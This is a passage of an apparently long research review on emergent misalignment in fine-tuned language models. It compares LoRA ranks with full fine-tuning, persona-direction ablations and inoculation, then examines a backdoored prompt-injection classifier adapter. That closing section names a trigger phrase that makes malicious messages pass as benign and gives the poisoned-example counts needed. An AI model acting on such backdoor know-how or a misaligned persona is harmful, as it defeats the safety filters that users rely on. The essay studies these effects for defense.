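Drake and Eberstadt did this to a 32-billion-parameter model that was misaligned after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They chose it because its misalignment rate was high enough to measure a drop. Removing the model's own persona direction in the most effective band of layers lowered the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Removing the persona direction at all layers lowered the rate to 3.1% but also damaged coherence. This model had no adapter, so the result is evidence that the persona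 direction contributes to misalignment, but not specifically to misalignment caused by an adapter.

Nadaf ran the corresponding test on a model with a misaligned adapter. Removing the persona subspace while the model generated answers reduced misalignment by 36% (95% confidence interval 17 to 52%), and removing a random subspace did not reduce it. In both experiments, much of the effect remained. The adapters may also act through other directions, or this kind of removal may be too crude to fully block the directions it targets.

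The effect was much larger when Nadaf removed the subspace throughout training. The misalignment rate was 0.0% instead of 27.7%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. An adapter that could not use the existing persona produced no broad misalignment, which looks like strong support for the switch account, but the adapter also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, in which case the test provides little evidence about how narrow training produces broad misalignment.

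Another of Nadaf's experiments left the activations free but restricted the weight updates, so that the trained matrices could not learn to write along the persona subspace. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. In the published adapters, too, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change. The adapter probably writes something else, which the frozen layers turn into activity along the persona directions. If so, the adapter is still a switch, but an investigator can't find it by searching the weights for the persona direction.

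Steering during training complicates this account. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Drake and Eberstadt pushed the activations toward the persona direction throughout full fine-tuning on insecure code. Tested without the push, the model was no more misaligned than a control trained with a random push. In another experiment, they pushed away from the persona direction during training on bad medical advice, and the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%.

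Both results make sense if training compensates for the experimenter's steering. When steering already supplies the persona, training instills less of it in the weights, and when steering suppresses the persona, training has to instill a stronger version to fit the data. The failure to install misalignment by steering is therefore not strong evidence against the switch account, but it does mean that holding the switch on during training will not make it stay on afterward.

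### One switch or several

Drake and Eberstadt compared the persona directions from four training sets and found little support for a universal misalignment direction in the base model, which adapters trained on different kinds of harmful data would all use. If there were one, a defender could find it once and monitor it in every adapted model.

They whitened the activations to correct for a common problem with comparing directions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two differences of means can look similar just because both lean toward the high-variance directions. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. This reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

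| Training sets compared | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|
| Insecure code and medical advice | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial advice | 0.12 |
| Insecure code and extreme sports | 0.11 |
| Medical advice and extreme sports | 0.10 |
| Financial advice and extreme sports | 0.04 |
| Insecure code and financial advice | 0.03 |

When Drake and Eberstadt computed the code direction from independently trained adapters, the cosines between the resulting directions were 0.75 to 0.84, so noise between training runs can't explain the low values in the table. The training method doesn't seem to explain them either. The code direction came from an adapter and the other three from full fine-tuning, but the largest overlap is between the code and medical advice directions, which came from different methods.

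The ablation experiment gives more direct evidence. Drake and Eberstadt removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, but its misalignment did not fall, even though this pair had the most overlap. A defender therefore could not have reduced the medical-advice model's misalignment by removing the direction found in the insecure-code model.

Nadaf found much more sharing. The persona subspaces for four subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected for random subspaces. Some of this overlap is unsurprising because the system prompts described a reckless speaker in every subject. But the three published adapters for medical, financial and sports advice also shifted the activations in very similar ways. Their sharing index was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

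The two studies differ in model size, training method and measure of overlap, and any of these could explain why they disagree. Adapters might also share an early effect on the model but differ in how they then produce misaligned answers. That would fit both sets of measurements, though neither study tested it. For now, the ablation result seems the best guide to what a defender could rely on, because it is based on behavior rather than geometry, but it comes from only one model and one pair of training sets.

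### A rank-one adapter for reasoning

Adapters that improve a model raise the same question of what they supply, and the answers are easier to score in that case. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai trained a rank-one adapter to make Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reason at length before answering. They trained it on 1,000 problems with worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. They also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for comparison.

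| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so the lowest of the three shares depends on a difference of three problems. Even so, the adapter clearly recovered most of the gain. A thousand examples can't have added much mathematics or science. Most of the necessary knowledge must already have been in the original model, and the adapter presumably made it work longer, check itself and use that knowledge better.

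However, the adapter's effect varied with the text. For each of its 448 values of a·x, Ward and colleagues collected the text on which the value was highest and had a language model describe the pattern. One value was consistently high on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before correcting themselves. Others responded to single-letter variables and exponents, or to the numbers in the names of molecules. The adapter's values responded to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning more often than neurons in the original model did.

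The labels are less certain than these examples suggest, because Ward and colleagues picked the examples for their clarity. The language model rated only 22% of the 448 values as having a single clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons. A label also describes when a value is high, not what the value does. When Ward and colleagues steered the model with the adapter's directions, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength for a noticeable effect. The model then tended to backtrack and write "Wait", and the researchers considered the results inconclusive.

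Removing parts of the adapter gave clearer results. Without the adapter's attention components, the model did worse than with the whole adapter but better than the original model. Without the components in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it did worse than the original on one benchmark and poorly on the others. A partial adapter can evidently perform worse than no adapter, which we would not expect if each component independently switched on a useful ability.

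"Switch" is therefore a slightly misleading word for this adapter. The knowledge comes from the base model, but the adapter contributes some information about when to use it, because its 448 values change as the reasoning proceeds. A misaligned adapter could work the same way, for example by pushing harder on requests for advice than on requests for a translation, and measuring its average push would not reveal the difference.

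### What the base model cannot supply

An adapter can also teach a model something it could not have known. Gröger and colleagues included two such behaviors, a letter cipher with an arbitrary key and an arbitrary lookup table. With only the constant part of the adapter, the models kept 74% of the gain on these, less than on any other kind of behavior. They kept 92% on simple transformations they could already perform, such as repeating the last word of the input.

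The 74% is still surprisingly high. A vector trained from the start to be constant did as well as a full adapter on the cipher and the table, even though the base model did not contain the key. Gröger and colleagues explain that the vector stores the table and the base model supplies the ability to use one. A fixed vector has thousands of entries at each layer, which is enough to carry new information, so the success of a steering vector doesn't prove that the base model already had the behavior and the vector only switched it on.

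Adapters can supply even more early in a model's training. Gröger and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on writing in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. After the model had trained on 9 billion tokens, a rank-8 adapter could make it produce at least 40 of the scripts, while a constant vector worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the constant vector did about as well as the adapter. Adapters thus supplied much of the behavior itself at the earlier checkpoint, but did little more than steer the model toward it at the later one.

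The best argument that the base model supplies the broad behavior in emergent misalignment is that the training data doesn't include it. The insecure-code examples contain nothing about husbands, dictators or the inferiority of women, so an adapter trained on them had no opportunity to store those answers. The base model also affects whether the broad behavior appears at all. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, the model wrote insecure code about twice as often as its control (roughly 21% compared with 10%) but showed little or no broad misalignment. Only 1.7% of its other answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for the control, a difference that could be due to chance.

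The narrow lesson may still be largely in the adapter. Bad medical advice includes specific false claims, which the adapter could store much as it stores a lookup table, although the base model was presumably trained on plenty of bad medical advice too. A backdoor is a clearer case. If an attacker picks a meaningless phrase as the trigger, nothing in the base model connects that phrase to the attacker's chosen output, so the adapter has to supply the connection even when the base model could already produce the output.

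## The same training data at rising rank and with full fine-tuning

If a small adapter causes broad misbehavior by activating a disposition the base model already has, a larger adapter, with more directions available, might learn only the narrow behavior and leave the rest of the model's behavior unchanged. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on Qwen2.5-32B by training adapters of four ranks on the same 6,000 insecure-code examples. They also compared low-rank training with full fine-tuning, which has no limit on rank. Broad misalignment fell as rank rose, and full fine-tuning produced almost none. However, the pattern did not appear in smaller models or with other training data, and rank may not be the only thing that differed between the runs.

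### Four ranks

At each rank, Drake and Eberstadt trained one adapter and sampled 800 answers to the eight standard questions, none of which mentions code.

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Narrow insecure-code rate | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

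Misalignment falls steadily even among the prose answers, so a shift from prose to code can't explain the whole decline. Models trained on code sometimes answer an ordinary question with a program, which would lower the misalignment rate without making the model behave better.

The two ends of the table differ by much more than chance in sampling answers would produce. The 95% interval is about 8.4 to 12.7% at rank 1 and 0.7 to 2.3% at rank 64. The intervals for ranks 1 and 8 overlap, and so do those for ranks 8 and 32. These intervals leave out variation between training runs, which seems to be large. In the same study, other rank-32 adapters gave 4.75% in one experiment and an average of 3.4% in another. In the run that Drake and Eberstadt left out of their transplant average, only 0.4% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, well below the 3.1% at rank 64. With one run per rank, we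 can't be confident that the decline is as smooth as the table suggests.

The narrow rate is even harder to interpret. Drake and Eberstadt say that it rises with rank, "albeit noisily", but it is the same at ranks 1 and 32. They report that the share of prose answers fell from about 80% to 12% across the four ranks. If the narrow rate is a share of all answers, it could have risen just because the models wrote more code.

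The 12% is hard to reconcile with the table. At rank 64, 1.3% of the 800 answers were misaligned, or about 10. If those were 3.1% of the coherent prose answers, there were over 300 coherent prose answers, about 40% of the total. Either most of the misaligned answers were code, or the percentages have different denominators.

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organization FAR.AI, also compares ranks on insecure code but reports a different pattern. Loss on held-out data fell steadily as rank rose, so larger adapters learned the coding task better. But misalignment was low at the smallest ranks and peaked at intermediate ones. If this is right, the smallest adapter isn't generally the most dangerous, even for this training set.

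### Low rank compared with full fine-tuning

The comparison between rank-32 adapters and full fine-tuning is better supported, because Drake and Eberstadt repeated it with four training seeds. In the instruction-tuned model, 3.4% of answers were misaligned with the adapters and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. In the model before instruction tuning, the rates were 1.8% and 0.06%. Adapters trained on secure code gave clearly lower rates than those trained on insecure code, but the rates for the two kinds of code were indistinguishable after full fine-tuning.

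Drake and Eberstadt tried full fine-tuning with learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and one to three passes through the data, and at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. Gentle or short training therefore does not seem to explain the low rate. They also checked whether the fully fine-tuned model's tendency to answer in code was hiding misalignment. Asking the coding version of the model to reason step by step raised its share of prose answers from 26% to 88%, but only 2 of 114 coherent prose answers were misaligned.

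The activations also moved differently. Adapters moved them toward the persona direction, with a cosine of 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64. Full fine-tuning moved them away from it, with a cosine of −0.10. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that full fine-tuning isn't equivalent to LoRA at a very high rank, since no adapter produced a negative cosine. This agrees with earlier findings that the two methods change the weights differently. For example, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found intruder dimensions in LoRA-trained models.

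But the reversal probably doesn't explain why full fine-tuning avoided misalignment. Over four seeds, full fine-tuning on secure code moved the activations away from the persona direction almost as far as full fine-tuning on insecure code did (−0.065 compared with −0.073). Full fine-tuning therefore seems to cause this shift in this model with either kind of code.

### Why a smaller adapter might do more damage

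Drake and Eberstadt explain the results by capacity. The model has to learn to write programs with security holes when nobody asked for them, without otherwise changing how it writes. A low-rank adapter, they suggest, has too few degrees of freedom to build a dedicated solution to this task. The base model already represents a malicious character, who would be somewhat more likely to write insecure code. Training therefore uses this character as a shortcut, and the character then shows up in answers about marriage and government. With higher rank or full fine-tuning, training can build the dedicated solution instead.

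The test for the shortcut was to nudge the model's activations toward the persona direction and measure the slope of the training loss. A negative slope means the nudge makes the training answers more likely. On insecure code, the slope before fine-tuning was −0.52 for the persona direction and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope for the persona direction was about −0.004, so the persona no longer helped. We would expect this if full fine-tuning had fit the data in another way.

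However, the slope was also −0.37 for secure code, and adapters trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Most of the slope for insecure code therefore can't be due to the code being insecure. Perhaps the persona direction also captures some feature of style that makes both kinds of completion more likely. Only the remaining difference, about −0.15, fits the explanation of a malicious character who writes bad code.

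Drake and Eberstadt also tested eight checkpoints to see whether full fine-tuning brought out the broad disposition early and suppressed it later. The misalignment rate never exceeded 0.75%. At the earliest checkpoint, step 11, most answers were still prose, so the low rate there wasn't due to the model answering in code. These results are good evidence that this run had no early phase of broad misalignment.

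These results give weaker evidence that full fine-tuning built a dedicated solution for insecure code. The narrow rate rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67, as it would if the model were learning to write insecure code, but the control model, trained on secure code, showed nearly the same rise. From step 20 onward, the narrow rate averaged 10.9% for the insecure-code model and 9.6% for the control. The insecure-code model's code had lower security scores on average (32.0 compared with 37.2 at the end), but the two models were much closer than we would expect from the account.

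Even a rank-one adapter should have enough room to store the training data, so "too little capacity" also can't just mean too little storage. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites an estimate that networks can store about two bits per weight, and counts 3 million weights in a rank-one adapter on all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter model. Such an adapter could hold about 6 million bits, and one for a 32-billion-parameter model could hold more. The article estimates that typical training text contains about one bit of information per token, so the 6,000 code answers would contain about 3 million bits even if they averaged 500 tokens each.

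The two-bit estimate applies to long training, and Drake and Eberstadt made a single pass through the data, so their adapters would have stored less. Still, a rank-one adapter on every matrix probably had enough storage. The capacity explanation is more plausible if the limit is on what the adapter can compute. Its change to each matrix responds to only one direction in the input, so it would struggle to recognize the many different places in a program where a security hole could go. This hypothesis is reasonable, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

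The size of the update does not seem to matter either. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty that pulled the weights toward their original values. Misalignment stayed between 0.12% and 1.12% at every penalty strength. But at the two strongest settings the model wrote no insecure code. It had barely learned the task, so those runs can't show the effect of learning it with a small update.

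### Did every rank get the same training?

An adapter's effect depends on its multiplier and learning rate as well as its rank, so a comparison of ranks has to control for both. Drake and Eberstadt used a LoRA variant from *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (Kalajdzievski, 2023) that multiplies the product of the adapter's two matrices by α/√r instead of α/r, where r is the rank. Kalajdzievski found that adapters of rank 4 to 2,048 all reached about the same loss with α/r, because the larger ones learned too slowly to benefit from their extra directions, and that the larger ones did better with α/√r.

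*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports a related problem. With α fixed at 8, an adapter with a nominal rank of 768 had an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry much of the update) below 50. Scaling by α/√r was therefore a sensible choice for a study of capacity, since it makes the adapter more likely to use the added rank.

But it doesn't make the runs equal in other respects. Drake and Eberstadt report α = 64 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for all their adapters "except for the rank ladder", their name for the comparison of four ranks. They also write that only the rank varied within the ladder, which suggests that they kept the same settings, but their appendix gives neither α nor the learning rate for the individual ranks. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) describes two common conventions, holding α fixed and raising it in proportion to rank, and under both the multiplier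 α/√r changes with rank.

The table below shows what each convention would mean here at a constant learning rate. The columns for the first update rely on an argument by Thinking Machines. At the start of training, each of an adapter's r directions contributes the same expected update whatever the rank, so the total update is proportional to r times the multiplier. The argument assumes the Adam optimizer, whose updates depend little on the overall size of the gradients.

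| Rank | Multiplier if α = 64 | First update relative to rank 1 | Multiplier if α = 2r | First update relative to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 22.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 23 |
| 32 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 181 |
| 64 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 512 |

Under either convention, higher-rank adapters would start learning faster than lower-rank ones, so the best learning rate might fall as rank rises. Others have found that it sometimes does. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) searched for the best rate at each rank with α = 2r. On a mathematics dataset, the best rate with Adam fell from 1 × 10⁻³ at rank 2 to 1 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 64. Thinking Machines, using α/r with α fixed, found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) attributes such differences in the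 effect of rank to how the multiplier is set and the matrices are initialized. A single learning rate for all four ranks would probably have suited some of them better than others.

It is unclear which way this would bias the result. Misalignment usually grows with more training on harmful data, so if the higher-rank adapters learned faster, they should have become more misaligned, and the true effect of rank would be larger than the table suggests. But with α = 64, the rank-one adapter had the largest multiplier, and its answers were both the most misaligned and the least coherent. The Stanford students saw the same combination when they multiplied a rank-one adapter's output by five. The rank-one adapter may have been so misaligned partly because its one direction was too strong.

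The total movement of the activations suggests that overall strength is not the whole explanation. Dividing the movement the study reports along the persona direction by its cosine gives a total of about 88 units at rank 1 and about 79 for a rank-32 adapter from the main experiment, a much smaller difference than the one in their misalignment rates. But we can't attribute the decline to rank alone without searching for the best learning rate at each rank, or comparing adapters that fit the training data equally well, with several runs of each.

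The comparison with full fine-tuning is more reliable. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt used half the full fine-tuning rate for LoRA (1 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 2 × 10⁻⁵), but their larger multiplier made up much of the difference. At rank 32, their multiplier was about 11.3, while Thinking Machines' was 1. A larger multiplier speeds up early learning much as a higher learning rate does, so their adapters started out as if the rate were about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, between five and six times the rate for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt also varied the full fine-tuning rate and found little misalignment. An unfair choice of learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 3.4% and 0.3%.

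### Smaller models and other training data

Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank comparison on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. In both, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank one. At 7 billion parameters, the slope of the training loss along the persona direction was close to the slope along a random direction. They suggest that the shortcut becomes useful somewhere between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The capacity account would then need an extra condition, because a rank-one adapter on a smaller model has even fewer weights, yet it didn't bring out the persona.

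The training data made an even larger difference. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% for good medical advice. The 7-billion-parameter model gave a similar result, about 24%. So full fine-tuning does not keep harmful training narrow in general. They also tried two other kinds of bad advice, and had the training answers rated for how openly harmful they were:

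| Training set, full fine-tuning | Openly harmful content (rating) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The sports advice had the weakest effect of the three kinds of advice, though it should have had the strongest if openly harmful training data caused the breadth. Drake and Eberstadt propose instead that the breadth depends on how far the task lies from the broad disposition in the model's representations. In their account, learning to give bad advice brings out the disposition even when capacity is plentiful, because the two are close. Insecure code is far from the disposition, so only a capacity-limited method learns the disposition as a shortcut.

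This proposal depends on measuring the distance, which nobody can yet do well. Drake and Eberstadt tried a geometric measure but say it only weakly distinguishes medical advice from code. They got a better result from the slope of the loss along the persona direction. After full fine-tuning, the size of the slope was 0.004 for code, 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for financial and 0.150 for medical advice, the same order as the datasets' misalignment rates. But they measured these slopes in models they had already trained, and a developer who had to train the model to get the slope could just test its answers.

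GPT-4o is an awkward case for the account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it broadly misaligned, and Drake and Eberstadt describe this as full fine-tuning. They suggest that insecure code may lie closer to the broad disposition in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B, but acknowledge that they can't check. If this distance can differ between models and nobody can measure it, the account can fit almost any result. As in Qwen2.5-32B, though, incorrect advice misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did.

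### Why rank one works at 14 billion parameters after all

Different training data may explain why Drake and Eberstadt's result was flat at 14 billion parameters, while Epifano got 28.5% from rank-one adapters on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Drake and Eberstadt compared ranks using insecure code, whereas Epifano trained on bad medical advice.

Nadaf's results on the same model suggest that the data explains most of the difference. Training on insecure code produced at most 5.2% misaligned answers, while training on bad advice produced 27.7%. A model of this size can therefore become misaligned, but insecure code has little effect.

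Adapter strength may also contribute to the flat result. Rao and colleagues trained their rank-one adapter with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a multiplier of 256. If Drake and Eberstadt kept to α = 64 and 1 × 10⁻⁵, the product of multiplier and learning rate in their rank-one run was an eighth as large. But they adapted many matrices rather than one, assuming the rank comparison used the same target modules as their other runs. And the Stanford students got 10.2% misaligned answers with α = 64 and a single adapted matrix. A weak adapter is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the flat result.

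One possible reason that advice spreads so much further than code is that the test questions are more like requests for advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated a prompt's subject from its task. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another. It spread less evenly between tasks, and was usually highest when the test task matched the training task. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because in both the model tells the user what to do.

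Askin and colleagues did not include coding, but their result suggests a simpler version of the distance idea. A model trained to give bad medical advice only has to change subject to give bad financial advice, while a model trained to write insecure code has to change task as well. If this is right, the low rates of misbehavior for insecure code partly reflect the choice of test questions, and coding tasks might reveal more.

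In an experiment with a small artificial language, they also found that misalignment spread less from tasks the model had learned poorly. That might help explain why insecure code has little effect on the smaller Qwen models, which presumably write code less reliably. This is a guess, since the experiment used only six tasks and a model the size of GPT-2 small.

### Truncating the medical update

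Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank of the weight update. Drake and Eberstadt tested how much of the update from training on bad medical advice is needed to produce misalignment. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, decomposed each difference into directions ordered by strength, and added only the strongest R directions back to the original model. Misalignment rose steadily with R and approached the full rate of about 22% toward the top of the tested range, which ended at R = 256. The same procedure with good medical advice produced almost no misalignment. They conclude that the misalignment is spread over many directions of the update.

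This result is consistent with the rank-one experiments. Truncation keeps only the strongest directions of an update that training could spread across many directions. Training a rank-one adapter instead searches for the single direction that has the most effect on its own, which needn't be the strongest direction of the full update. A behavior can therefore be spread out after full fine-tuning and still fit in a rank-one adapter. An investigator who finds a misaligned rank-one adapter learns little about which directions would carry the same behavior in a fully fine-tuned model.

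The same procedure was inconclusive for insecure code. Truncated updates gave at most 1.5% misaligned answers, and updates from secure code gave just as many.

### The lower-loss explanation

Drake and Eberstadt report that Soligo and colleagues have a rival explanation of why the effects of narrow training spread. Soligo and colleagues hold that the broad solution has lower loss and is more stable than the narrow one. On this view, a model becomes generally harmful because that fits the training data better than being harmful only about, say, medicine. Askin and colleagues summarize the same work as finding that harmful training on a narrow subject moves a model more easily toward general misalignment than toward misbehavior confined to that subject.

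Drake and Eberstadt also think that training shifts the model toward the persona because this lowers the loss, but the two explanations differ on what happens when capacity is plentiful. Full fine-tuning can make any change an adapter can, so if the broad solution fitted the insecure-code data best, full fine-tuning should have been able to find it. On Qwen2.5-32B, it didn't. This is evidence against the lower-loss view as a general rule, provided that full fine-tuning fitted the data at least as well as the adapters did.

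The lower-loss view explains the results for bad medical advice at least as well as the capacity account does. The misalignment appears with both a rank-one adapter and full fine-tuning, so it does not require limited capacity. Drake and Eberstadt explain this case by saying that the advice lies close to the broad disposition, but in practice that is hard to distinguish from saying that the broad solution has lower loss. The capacity account therefore depends mainly on results from insecure code in one model, and so far only some of those results come from more than one training run.

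### Attempts to keep the training narrow

If capacity were the problem, the obvious remedy would be a higher rank. By Thinking Machines' count of operations, going from rank 1 to rank 64 on a square matrix 5,120 wide adds less than 4% to the arithmetic needed for training, so Drake and Eberstadt's view that this would be too expensive for the largest models seems true only of full fine-tuning. The better objection is that raising the rank may not work. FAR.AI found the most misalignment at intermediate ranks, and Nguyen's rank-32 adapters, trained on bad advice, weakened the model's preference for harmless outcomes far more than the rank-one adapters did.

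A more promising remedy is inoculation, which changes how the training prompts describe the task. Drake and Eberstadt added text to each prompt that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise the user had explicitly requested. The model can then give the training answer without acting maliciously. With rank-32 adapters, inoculation reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0% in the instruction-tuned model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the model before instruction tuning. It also nearly eliminated the movement toward the persona direction.

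The effect is plausible, and it matches the earlier control in which Betley and colleagues presented vulnerable code as course material. But Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model per condition, and one of their ordinary rank-32 runs also came out close to zero, so the exact figure of 0.0% is not very reliable. Inoculation also weakened the narrow behavior, reducing the share of coherent code that was insecure from 27.8% to 9.7%. That is a further benefit for a developer who never wanted insecure code, but a drawback for a researcher who wants an adapter that misbehaves only on coding tasks.

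A score of zero on ordinary questions also does not rule out misalignment that depends on context. The model may have learned to associate the behavior with security exercises, so a fair test of inoculation would include prompts that mention such exercises.

Drake and Eberstadt also removed the component of the later-layer activations along the persona direction at every step of training, then tested the model without this removal. Misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead and 4.75% with no intervention. The model still learned most of the narrow behavior, with an insecure-code rate of 8.0%, compared with 10.4% for the random direction. This worked better than Nadaf's similar experiment, in which removing a whole persona subspace also stopped the adapter from learning its training data. Again, each condition had only one run.

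Pushing against the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice had the opposite effect, raising misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, as mentioned earlier. The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model and subtracted a fixed multiple of the direction from its activations throughout training, but not during the test. Misalignment rose in all three training seeds. In the one seed tested at two strengths, the rate was 24.0% with no push, 37.8% with the weaker push and 51.2% with the stronger. Pushing along random directions gave rates of 15.5 to 19.4%, below the rate with no push. The increase is therefore specific to the persona direction, and it is among the best-replicated results in the study.

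Drake and Eberstadt conclude that working against the persona direction helps when the persona is a shortcut for a distant task such as insecure code, and backfires when the training data is openly harmful. But the two experiments also differed in model size, training method and, probably most importantly, how they changed the activations. Suppose fitting the data requires a component of 3 along the persona direction. If the experimenter subtracts 4 throughout training, the weights have to supply 7 to fit the data, and all 7 remain when the subtraction stops. If the experimenter instead removes the whole component, it is zero whatever the weights supply, so increasing their contribution doesn't improve the fit.

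On this reading, the increase to 50% comes from subtracting a fixed amount and might also occur with insecure code. Nadaf's removal experiment gives this some support, because misalignment fell even though the training data was openly harmful. However, the adapter failed to learn that data, so the comparison is imperfect. Until someone tries both interventions on the same model and data, subtracting a persona vector during training looks riskier than projecting it out, even when the training data isn't openly harmful.

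## A backdoor in a prompt-injection classifier's adapter

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants its effect to be narrow, which the insecure-code experiments rarely achieved. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examines how narrow a backdoor is and whether it can be detected from the adapter's weights.

Lelle's adapter turns Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct into a security filter that labels each incoming message as benign or as a prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model ignore its instructions. A developer might download such an adapter to protect an application that passes text from users or web pages to a language model. The backdoored version labels as benign any malicious message that begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standards document.

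### From no effect to full effect

Lelle kept all 546 labeled messages in the clean training set and added a few poisoned examples, which were injections with the trigger in front and the wrong label. The adapter had rank 16 and covered seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. Lelle measured attack success by putting the trigger in front of the 60 injections in the test set and counting how many the filter let through. Clean accuracy is the share of all 116 test messages that the filter labeled correctly when the trigger was absent.

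| Poisoned examples | Training runs | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 3 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 18 | 3 | 45.6% | 95.7% |
| 20 | 3 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9% | 96.8% |
| 24 | 3 | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 94.8% |

With 10 poisoned examples, the trigger got one injection in 60 past the filter. With 25, about 4% of the enlarged training set, it got all of them past. Between those two counts, results varied widely from run to run. At 22 examples, the standard deviation across three runs was 21.7 percentage points. Lelle attributes this variation to which injections were picked for poisoning, but the same random seed also set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data, so any of these could be responsible.

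Clean accuracy hardly moved, as we should expect, because the ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger. One test message is worth 0.9 points, so the accuracies in the table differ by at most about three messages. A developer who checked the adapter's advertised accuracy would confirm it without detecting the backdoor.

The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed fewer poisoned examples. Attack success averaged 25.6% with 5 examples, 85.0% with 10 and 96.1% with 15, while the smaller model reached only 31.1% with 15. At the same rank, an adapter for the larger model also has more weights because the matrices it covers are bigger, so we can't tell whether the better base model or the bigger adapter made the difference.

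### A half-working backdoor at rank 8

With 25 poisoned examples, attack success averaged 52.8% across three runs at rank 8 (range 51.7 to 55.0%) and reached 100% in all three runs at rank 32. At rank 16, the single run with 25 examples also reached 100%, and three runs each with 23 and 24 examples came close. Clean accuracy was about the same at every rank.

Higher rank thus strengthened the implanted behavior, whereas it weakened broad misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment. The difference makes sense if the base model already contains most of a misaligned persona, while the adapter has to learn the link between an RFC number and the label "benign".

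The rank-8 adapter is less likely to have run out of capacity, since its roughly 9.2 million weights are far more than it would need to store a short phrase. Training lasted 200 steps of 16 examples, so the adapter saw each example five or six times. Lelle didn't vary the length of training, and a longer run at rank 8 might have produced a fully reliable backdoor.

The comparison does avoid one problem with the insecure-code ranks. Lelle kept α at 16, so with the usual α/r scaling the multiplier is 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. By Thinking Machines' argument, this makes the first updates the same size at every rank, so the larger adapters had no initial advantage. If anything, Kalajdzievski's results suggest that this scaling puts larger adapters at a disadvantage. Either way, a low rank offers users little protection, because whoever trains the adapter chooses both the rank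 and the number of poisoned examples.

### Which phrases work as triggers

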